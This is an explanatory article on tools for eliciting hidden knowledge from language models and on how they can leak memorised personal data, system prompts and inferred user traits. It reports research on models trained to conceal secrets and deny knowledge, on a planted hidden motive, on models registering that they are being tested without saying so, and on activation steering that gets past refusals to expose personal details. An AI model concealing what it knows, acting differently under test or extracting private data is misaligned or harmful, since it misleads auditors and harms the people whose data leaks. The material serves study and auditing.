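# How tools that reveal hidden knowledge in AI models can also leak secrets and private data

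## What a model holds and who can look

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model can hold information that it does not state when asked, such as passages from the documents its developer trained it on, confidential instructions from the company that runs it, or a guess about the age or income of the person typing. Elicitation means getting a model to reveal such information, or reading it out of the model's internal numbers. Safety researchers have built a growing set of elicitation tools, which they use in audits, or planned investigations of what a model holds or how it behaves.

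The tools do not separate what an auditor needs from what is private. A method that exposes a model's concealed habit may also reveal a stranger's medical history or a company's trade secret. Whether anyone can build a tool that reveals only what its user is entitled to know depends partly on where in the model the information sits and partly on how much of the model's internals that user can see.

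### From training data to reply

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February of that year, describes how developers build a model in stages. First, they collect and clean a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the model makes predictions about this text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on smaller, chosen datasets or reward the outputs that people prefer. A hospital supplier might use this stage to adapt a general model to radiology. When training stops, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

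A model is only one component of a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. Other firms can rent a model through an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another) and build their own products on it, such as a shop's customer service chatbot. Some developers publish the weights of their models, called open-weight models, for anyone to download.

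During use, the model splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or word-pieces, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. These are the activations, and they differ with every text. From the last layer's list the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

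pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The user sees one token per step. The logits also contain a score for each of the many thousands of tokens that did not appear.

### Weights, hidden context and activations

Most of what a model's weights retain from the training data is general patterns of language and fact, but some passages can be recovered almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Weights can also hold facts that no training document states. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 500 personal questions whose answers always suited a user of one gender but never named that gender. The model still learned the gender and applied it to new questions. Deleting every explicit mention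 of a fact from the training text therefore does not guarantee that the fact is absent from the weights.

A second store is the hidden context, everything the model receives that the user does not see. Its main part is usually the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the Claude apps start every conversation with one, to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour. Anthropic publishes at least one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The software developer Willison, who tracks these prompts on his blog, asked Claude about an instruction missing from the published text. Claude listed further blocks that follow the core prompt when particular features are on, including memory notes, tools for searching past chats and rules for citing web pages.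 A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence on its own, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the published version covers only some chats.

Hidden context can identify the user too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gives the model the email address of a logged-in user's account. The August 2026 study *user awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, tested Claude with 280 user identities on tasks where identity should not matter. When the user was named as the researcher who leads Claude's character training, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said fell by 5 percentage points, and it replied to borderline requests with suspicion 7.3 points less often. In its written reasoning, Claude mentioned recognising a user in only 118 of 14,066 trials, so a reader usually couldn't tell from the text whether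 a hidden line naming the user had affected the answer.

Activations, the third store, can carry information that nobody typed. Researchers use the term "user model" for what a model infers about the person it is talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for one in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model now several generations old. They generated conversations in which the imaginary user had a known age, gender, education or economic status, and trained probes on the resulting activations. Each probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the user is over 64. Then 19 people chatted with the system. After six turns, the probes' readings for age, gender and education matched what participants said about themselves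 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe may earn such a score merely because the input text gives the answer away. He proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the text can reach without any look inside the model. He applied this comparison to four well-known probing studies, including work on users' demographics, and found that some of their claims hold while the text largely explains others. Without this comparison, a high score cannot establish an internal user model. The comparison also matters for privacy. If the wording alone reveals a trait, anyone with the transcript can make much the same guess without looking inside the model, so restricting access to the activations would not by itself protect the user.

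A model's wrong guess about a user can also do harm, because it affects how the model treats that person. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover what three open-weight models infer about a user, whether or not the inferences are correct. They compressed the models' activations into 128 numbers that preserved most of the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, then wrote altered numbers back in. In Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped the answer about the chosen trait 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. It also flipped answers about other traits 37% of the time. Changing the user's inferred intent changed whether a model refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same.

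### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out levels of access that later writers on audits have adopted. With black-box access, a person can only send text to a model and read its replies. With white-box access, they can also read and change the weights and activations, for instance by training the model further. Grey-box access lies in between, and a common form is a service that returns logits or, more often, log-probabilities along with the reply. Log-probabilities are the logits minus a constant that is the same for every token at that step. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor who has the training data can search it for a patient's name, but can't search the weights that way.

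The privacy literature uses some of the same terms differently. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025), a survey of tests for whether a record was in the training data, defines grey-box access as knowing part of that data, and its definition of white-box access includes having all of it. Someone who receives log-probabilities but knows nothing about the training set is therefore a grey-box auditor under Casper and colleagues' definition but a black-box attacker under Wu and Cao's. Casper and colleagues' usage is more helpful for audits because it separates what a person can see in the model from what the person already knows.

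Outside auditors of the leading commercial models mostly have black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators typically get days when they might want weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some government tests and pilots with non-profits have involved deeper access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still describes such access as "highly limited". By contrast, anyone who downloads an open-weight model, including people no auditor would vouch for, has white-box access to it.

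### Whose secrets are at stake

The people a leak could harm most may never have used the model. The training text includes their names, addresses or illnesses, often without their knowledge, and they cannot check what the weights retain. Authors face a similar problem with their work, which a model may reproduce without permission or payment.

Even grey-box access can expose the developer's own secrets. A model computes its logits by multiplying its final list of activations by a fixed matrix, so the possible sets of logits fill a space with only as many dimensions as that list has numbers. Anyone who collects enough of the returned scores can therefore work out the length of the list, called the model's width, which companies tend to keep secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), researchers used log-probabilities to do this to a commercial service, and OpenAI restricted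 the feature after they disclosed the attack. Charnock and colleagues add that an auditor may learn where the safety filters are weak, or unintentionally carry know-how from one company to a rival.

Businesses that build on somebody else's model keep their own secrets in its hidden context. A system prompt may contain pricing rules, supplier names or wording that took months to get right. Users' identities may also sit in the hidden context, and a probe may read their traits from the activations. Five of the 19 people in the study by Chen and colleagues said it was uncomfortable to see the model's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy. Yet participants rated their desire to see those inferences at an average of 6.11 out of 7. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) cites earlier work that calls such disclosure an ethical need because people may want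 to know or adjust the traits a model has assigned to them.

### Why auditors look anyway

A model's reply can omit information that shaped it. Cywiński and colleagues also trained their model to deny knowing the user's gender. The model still gave advice that suited that gender while claiming not to know it, so an auditor who only asked the model would have been falsely reassured.

A related problem occurs in models that nobody trained to conceal anything. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built a tool at Anthropic that turns activations into English sentences, and used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In ten of 16 sets of tests, the sentences for more than 5% of transcripts indicated that the model had registered that it was being tested. In seven of those ten sets, the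 model's own text never mentioned being tested. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

The same tool helped explain why an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's output repeatedly included a guess that the user's first language was Russian, and the team later found faulty training examples that accounted for the behavior. The tool also reveals users' gender and occupation, but it sometimes invents details, so its output about a person may be false.

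### A clinic's assistant

In a hypothetical case, a family clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model on ten years of letters to and from patients so that it can answer questions in the clinic's own manner. A software supplier writes a confidential system prompt with rules for deciding who gets an urgent appointment. A man then writes in about dizziness. He does not give his age, but the model's activations encode a guess that he is over seventy.

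| What the assistant holds | Where it sits | Who might want it | Who is hurt if it comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter about a patient's HIV diagnosis | Weights | An auditor testing for leaks; a prying relative or employer | The patient |
| The rules for urgent appointments | Hidden context | An auditor checking that they are safe; a rival supplier; a patient hoping to jump the queue | The supplier, and the patients who then wait longer |
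| The guess that the user is past seventy | Activations | An auditor checking whether older people get worse advice; an insurer; the user, who may want to correct it | The user, whether or not the guess is right |

The letter has a close counterpart in real research. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a model on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices, all of whom had at least one sensitive diagnosis. They then considered what different outsiders might already know. A casual acquaintance knows a patient's age and occupation, a pharmacist knows some of the medicines, and a billing clerk or anyone at home who sees an appointment reminder knows the date, the doctor and the practice. With public details alone, the model's output revealed diagnoses no better than chance, but with the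 appointment details it did far better. This required only black-box access. The risk in such a clinic comes less from a distant hacker than from someone who already knows the patient slightly, and such a person is well placed to cause the harms the paper lists, from discrimination at work to violence.

The clinic's auditor has good reason to ask whether someone could extract letters from the model, but doesn't need to read any. The most direct way to show that it's possible is to extract a letter, which exposes its contents to the auditor.

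## How auditors bring out what a model does not say

Researchers mostly avoid the clinic auditor's problem by testing their tools on secrets they made up. A planted secret harms nobody when it leaks, and the researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often a tool finds it. It is harder to tell whether the same tools find secrets that nobody planted, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

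### Three models that keep a secret

Much of this work uses a benchmark that Cywiński and colleagues published in October 2025 and later revised. It contains three kinds of model. The first infers the user's gender but denies knowing it. The second gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never names it. The third receives an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and symbols. It decodes the instruction (to reply in Polish, say) and follows it, but never reveals what it was.

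The auditor is a smaller language model than the one it examines, because whoever checks the most advanced models will probably have to use weaker ones. It is told what kind of secret to look for. In each trial, it reads one exchange with the model and any output from an elicitation tool, then guesses the secret.

| Secret | Model that keeps it | Auditor | What the auditor guesses | Success of the best black-box methods |
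|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 4B | The word, in one try | Low |
| An encoded instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot decode Base64 | The instruction, in five tries | Over 90% |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 4B | Male or female, in one try | Over 90% |

The black-box methods change the text the model continues, so that it no longer writes in the role where it learned to keep the secret. The success rates in the table come from prompts that ask for the secret directly. On these prompts, white-box tools also helped the auditor find the instruction and the gender, but less than the black-box methods did. Almost every method failed on the secret word. The black-box methods did poorly there because training had strongly suppressed that particular English word.

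In the first version of the paper, white-box tools did far better on the secret word. The team had trained that version's word and gender models without any unrelated conversation, and the models' activations were biased towards the secret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes how training on a narrow subject generally leaves strong traces that even simple tools can read. The advantage disappeared once Cywiński's team mixed ordinary chat into the training data, but the revised paper's abstract still ranks white-box tools first for the secret word.

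For two of the three secrets, an auditor who could only send text did better than one who could read the activations. This weakens the case for giving auditors white-box access just to find secrets of this kind, although some of the black-box methods need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives.

### Logit lens and sparse autoencoders

The simplest white-box tool in the benchmark is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It computes logits from a middle layer's activation as if that activation came from the last layer, and the auditor reads the highest-scoring tokens. In an example the researchers chose for its clarity, the lens returned "gold", "sorry", the Turkish "altın" and the Spanish "dorada" while the "gold" model was refusing to name its word.

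The lens fails when the model is not using the secret at that moment. A model can refuse a direct question without computing the secret word, which leaves nothing in the activations to find. This is why the white-box tools did poorly when the prompts asked for the word outright. The lens also outputs single word-pieces, so it suits a secret like "gold" better than a plan or a motive.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of learned patterns, called features. A person or another model labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For the "gold" model, the labels included "references to precious metals, particularly gold and silver". Many features are active at once, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked each feature f by

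score(f) = (average activation of f at the chosen tokens) × log(1 / d_f)

where d_f is how often f is active in text generally. Features that respond to almost anything therefore drop down the list. Even so, a feature about yellow fever ranked high for the "gold" model. The auditor did better with lists of tokens than with the written labels.

A more serious limit is that the dictionary contains only patterns that were common enough in its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which auditors uncovered a planted motive with an autoencoder trained on the documents used to plant it, but failed with one trained on other text. The tool may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents.

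### Activation Oracles

With an Activation Oracle, the auditor can put a question to an activation in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model to accept activations alongside text. The auditor runs the target on a prompt, saves its activations, and writes a question for the oracle after a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds one saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

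h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which is a list of numbers treated as an arrow. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as the oracle's own activation. Without this rescaling, activations from different sources could be far too large or too small for the oracle to use.

The team trained its oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were tasks in which the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the saved activations. None of the activations came from a model with a planted secret. The oracle still named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box tool, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. Black-box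 methods identified the encoded instruction much more often. The oracles also recovered some facts about invented people from models that had learned their biographies.

Nobody had trained these oracles to express doubt, so they gave wrong guesses as readily as right ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested ways to tell right guesses from wrong ones. Their four oracles named the secret word in 17% to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not help, and one oracle gave 100% to both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking it the same question twenty times and counting how often the answers agreed worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Scoring every word on a list of candidates worked best, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no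 such list.

The choice of layer can matter just as much. An oracle was right 6% of the time when given activations from halfway through the model Qwen3.6-27B, and 41% of the time when given activations from three-quarters of the way through. An auditor who tried only the halfway layer could easily conclude that there was nothing to find.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies two more faults. An oracle's answers are often too vague to check, and it can sometimes succeed by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that, as any reader of the transcript could. Garg proposed comparing a probe's results with what the text alone reveals, and the same comparison would be a sensible check for oracles.

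In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) found that oracles were worse at revealing what a model hides when they had been trained on that model's activations. They trained copies of the small model Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words, among them "leaf" and "moon", and then trained oracles on different copies. The results were clearest for models that gave hints and had seen no ordinary chat during fine-tuning. For these models, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" mostly missed "leaf" but did much better on "moon".

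The oracles that failed to name the hidden word still contained it. A probe could detect it, and undoing the fine-tuning in a block of middle layers partly restored the answer. The oracles probably failed because the word left a trace in every training example and so never helped them distinguish one answer from another, but the experiments located the failure without establishing its cause. When the models had learned to refuse rather than hint, every oracle did worse and the gap between them narrowed. In practice, it is better to train the oracle on a version of the model from before it learned the secret, though an outside auditor of a finished commercial model may not have one.

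### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, and an auditor who doesn't suspect anything won't ask the right one. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 work without a question. Each consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which start as copies of the target model. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes an explanation of it, a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor receives only this explanation and produces an estimate of the original activation. If the estimate is close, the explanation must have carried information about the activation.

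Let h be the activation, z the explanation and R(z) the reconstructor's attempt. Training reduces the reconstruction loss

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where E stands for the average over many activations and explanations. The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, which means that 20% to 40% of the variation between activations did not survive the trip through text.

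At first, a copy of the model that receives a raw activation writes nonsense. The team therefore began by fine-tuning both halves on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer tries out explanations and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The reward depends only on the reconstruction, but a penalty for drifting too far from the starting style keeps the text readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations turned to gibberish while the score went up.

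The verbalizer could in principle have developed a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. To test for this, the team paraphrased explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether explanations relate to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the second line then ended with "mouse" or "house".

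### What the autoencoders found in audits

The unexpected Russian replies are the best example of the tool working. The explanations referred to Russian before the user's message had mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the explanations named the right language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so the conclusion no longer depends on the explanations being right.

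In a more controlled test, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Invented research documents had taught the model that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, share 52 mistaken preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. The auditor succeeded if it found the motive behind the model's odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

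That is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in more than four out of five games. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the target, so it had indirect exposure to the invented documents. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer included individual habits but never the motive. When the auditor could search the pre-training documents, it usually found the invented research almost at once, and the explanations were little more than a distraction.

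Claude seemed to recognise some tests more often than others, without mentioning it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, explanations showed signs of recognition 16% of the time. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on. The rates mostly fell when researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the explanations reflect real suspicion.

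Detection rates can also be too low. In a simulation that gave Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer, the tool detected Claude's suspicion of a test less often than Claude stated it openly. The team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long transcript, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about every activation it reads. Covering a whole transcript is impractical if it is longer than about ten thousand tokens, so an auditor has to choose where to look and may miss the relevant passage.

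### Invented details

Explanations often contain wrong details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations got broad themes right more often than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They therefore read explanations for themes and look for other evidence. But they could check only claims about the input text. Nobody can directly check whether the model "suspected" something, so the error rate for the claims auditors care about most is unknown.

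Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open-weight models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text, and those claims took up more than half of each explanation on average. A judge that saw only the explanations could still answer questions about the source's topic, tense or language with 79% to 86% accuracy. The count of unsupported claims probably overstates the errors somewhat, because a claim such as "The user's first language is Russian" would count as unsupported if the user never said so, even where it correctly describes what the model inferred.

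The same team repeated the training on three open-weight models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente's team had found that the rate stayed roughly constant in Claude. The disagreement is hard to settle because the two teams used different models and judges, but neither found that further training fixes the problem.

The training objective makes this unsurprising. The wrong king from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor land in the right area, so a false detail can earn a reward. Some true information, on the other hand, earns nothing. Anthropic's method scales every activation to length 1, and Lek's team shows that the lowest loss any reconstructor can then achieve for an explanation z is

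2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could have produced z. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that correctly narrows this down to east or west has ruled out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the loss stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit. The team's alternative training method does reward such information, and unsupported claims increased less under it.

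*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the same weakness more directly. A monitoring model given the explanations chose the true account of an activation over accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, the model chose the true account only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An explanation can therefore clearly describe the right activation and still be of little help in deciding whether a particular statement about it is true.

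In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, and vague claims are less likely to be false. They also found that training for longer can make the tool worse for auditing. Explanations became less likely to reveal the period in which a book was written, or the method behind the answer to a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. A high FVE is therefore a poor guide to whether an autoencoder will help an auditor.

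### Secrets nobody planted

Cywiński's team gave each of its models a secret in a single round of fine-tuning. A secret that emerges over months of varied training may be spread more widely through the model and harder to find. Several groups have since tried the tools on knowledge and behaviour that no researcher deliberately trained into a model.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess when a book was written, or the age or first language of a writer, after removing texts that revealed the answer. With almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from an autoencoder's explanations of its activations than from the text itself. So the autoencoder had brought out information that the model held but couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not have needed the activations.

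Censored models are a harder test. Developers in China train their models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they still hold the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on such subjects and compared the models' answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model. Several black-box methods worked, including on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. One method that had been among the best at revealing planted secrets produced less honest answers than simply asking did. Sparse autoencoders showed no clear benefit.

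Changing the weights produced the largest gain. Over ten answers to each question, one 8-billion-parameter model revealed 26% of the facts. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. The new training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat also made the models more truthful, which suggests that some of these methods work by weakening the tendency to conceal facts and do little to encourage honesty. None of the methods eliminated false answers.

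One sobering result about tools that read activations comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected thousands of odd behaviours from ordinary use and measured what caused them by editing the prompt and running the model again. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a programming function because somebody had named its parameters "max" and "min". A second model then had to predict whether a particular edit, such as renaming the parameters, would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the shift was 15 points or less.

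Some of the predicting models could also consult an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None did better than a model that only read the transcript, across two target models and three families of predicting model. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. Their output almost never stated that the feature had caused the behaviour.

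The test does not cover everything auditors do. Most of the behaviours it included were simple mistakes, while Anthropic's audits often concern more elaborate behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool the program that grades it. Auditors also want to know what a model had registered at the time, which is a separate question from what would have changed its behaviour. Still, Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them experimentally. They add that most of the case studies in Anthropic's published audits do not compare the findings with those of a reader who had only the transcript, so nobody can tell how much the tools contributed.

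## When the same tools return personal data

Activation Oracles have recovered facts about invented people, but the clearest evidence that work on activations can expose real people comes from steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes. Researchers choose a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and add a multiple of it:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction, and α sets the size and sign of the change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to check an explanation, turning a rhyme about a rabbit into one about a mouse. Two other teams have used steering to make models reveal personal data.

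### Steering past a refusal

In *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (July 2025), Nakka, Jiang and colleagues tested whether steering could make a model answer a private question that it normally avoids. They asked seven open-weight models about the sexual orientation of 863 public figures whose orientation was already public. Without steering, the share of answers that stated an orientation ranged from 1.5% to 84% across the models.

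The researchers then trained probes on three of the models to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would refuse or answer. They asked again about people whose orientation the model had not stated, this time using directions from the probes to steer the activations towards an answer.

| Model | People whose orientation the model did not state at first | Stated at least once with steering | Judged to include true personal details at least once |
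|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 769 | 628 (82%) | 505 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 301 | 289 (96%) | 260 |
| GLM-4 9B | 264 | 212 (80%) | 146 |

These figures overstate what an attacker could learn. The team tried 66 versions of the intervention on each person and counted a success if any of them worked. The question has only a few likely answers, so a model that guessed differently each time would soon be right. The study did not compare its results with guessing. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the answers were true, relying on its own knowledge. The researchers then checked answers by hand, but only until they had confirmed ten people for each model. These checks show that true disclosures happen, but how often is uncertain.

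Some of the confirmed answers also named the person's partner, which is much harder to guess than an orientation. In those cases the fact was very probably already in the weights, and the refusal only kept it out of the reply. The study exposed no secrets, because it used only public information about well-known people. Private individuals appear in far fewer training documents, and the results give no estimate of the risk to them.

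### One direction for many people

A direction need not concern any particular person. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (February 2026), Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues looked for directions that make a model more likely to write any email address, phone number or name. They fine-tuned three models, with between 125 million and 8 billion parameters, on two collections of real emails. One holds over 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron, made public after an investigation into the company. The other holds over 174,000 emails between members of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web.

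The team labelled everything that looked like a personal detail in text the model had generated, and learned each direction from the labelled text. This required neither the training emails nor any real person's data. They then generated 200,000 texts with each method and counted the distinct personal details that also appeared in the training emails.

Adding the direction to plain random sampling raised the count in 15 of 18 combinations of model, email collection and type of detail. Adding it to a stronger method, which first searches for prompts likely to draw out personal data, raised the count in 12 of 18. In the largest gain, the number of names from Llama 3 8B rose from 38,411 to 51,810. But steering can also lower the count. The same model, trained on the other collection, produced 3,840 email addresses without the direction and 273 with it.

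Every detail in these counts occurs in the training emails, but a common name could match by chance. Phone numbers are better evidence because a model is unlikely to produce a real one by chance. Plain sampling from Phi-2, a model trained on the Enron emails, recovered 2,299 real phone numbers without the direction and 3,506 with it. An auditor with the training data can check every number, but someone without the emails can't easily tell the real ones from those the model made up.

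Steering also found details that the other methods missed. In the comparison the team illustrates, each method was the only one to find between 1% and 13% of the details. An auditor who used only text prompts would therefore underestimate how much personal data the model could release, which is a good reason to use steering in a privacy audit.

Both studies needed white-box access, so a customer of a commercial chatbot could not repeat them. But Marchyok and colleagues also built the direction permanently into the smallest model's weights, so that people could later use it by sending text alone. The effect was weaker. The altered model released more personal details in 7 of 12 tests, with at most about 200 extra in any test.

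### Guesses about the user

Each phone number in that count appeared in somebody's email. A tool that reads activations can also reveal a user's gender or occupation, even if no document states it. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of security and privacy, distinguishes data extraction, which recovers memorised training content, from attribute inference, which targets sensitive traits that nobody disclosed. The natural language autoencoders perform attribute inference when their explanations mention a user's gender or job and the conversation only implies it.

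To protect users, a developer can search the training data for a memorised phone number and remove it before training the next model. This doesn't work for a trait that the model infers about a user, because the model derives it from each conversation using general patterns that it needs for other purposes. The inference may also be wrong.

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined how little information a model needs for such a guess. They wrote 2,500 conversations in which imaginary users stated their gender, race and social class, and trained probes on the activations of four open-weight models. They then tested the probes on conversations in which users mentioned only a name or a job. In Magistral, the probes correctly ranked a typically female first name against a typically male one about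 99% of the time, and did almost as well with surnames most common among Black or white Americans. In Qwen3 14B, the gender reading for a job closely followed the share of women in that job (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match).

These readings reflect who usually has a given name or job. They are wrong about a man with a typically female name, and most probably wrong about many male nurses. They also reveal little that a reader couldn't guess from the name or job in the conversation. Garg found the same problem in the LLaMa2Chat-13B probes of Chen and colleagues. On the team's generated conversations, the probes scored 0.98 for age and 0.94 for gender, while simple counts of words and letter sequences scored 0.98 and 0.92. The conversations had been written to suit each trait, so their wording revealed the trait.

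Bazzani and Mossing used texts by real people, including bloggers of known age and English learners from nine native-language groups. An autoencoder's explanations helped Qwen3-8B guess these traits, but the team's improved autoencoders did no better than the original on bloggers' ages. Age was harder to infer than native language even for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the text itself, so the activations may contain little information about age.

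*Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that relatively simple models can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments alone. An auditor's tool still makes such guesses easier to use, because it turns a guess spread across thousands of numbers into a sentence that someone can store, search or pass on.

Such a sentence can do harm whether or not it is true. A correct guess may reveal something the user chose to leave out. For example, *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)* (2026) points out that native language often correlates with nationality, ethnicity or migration status. A wrong guess can also be linked to the user, who can't correct it if they never see it.

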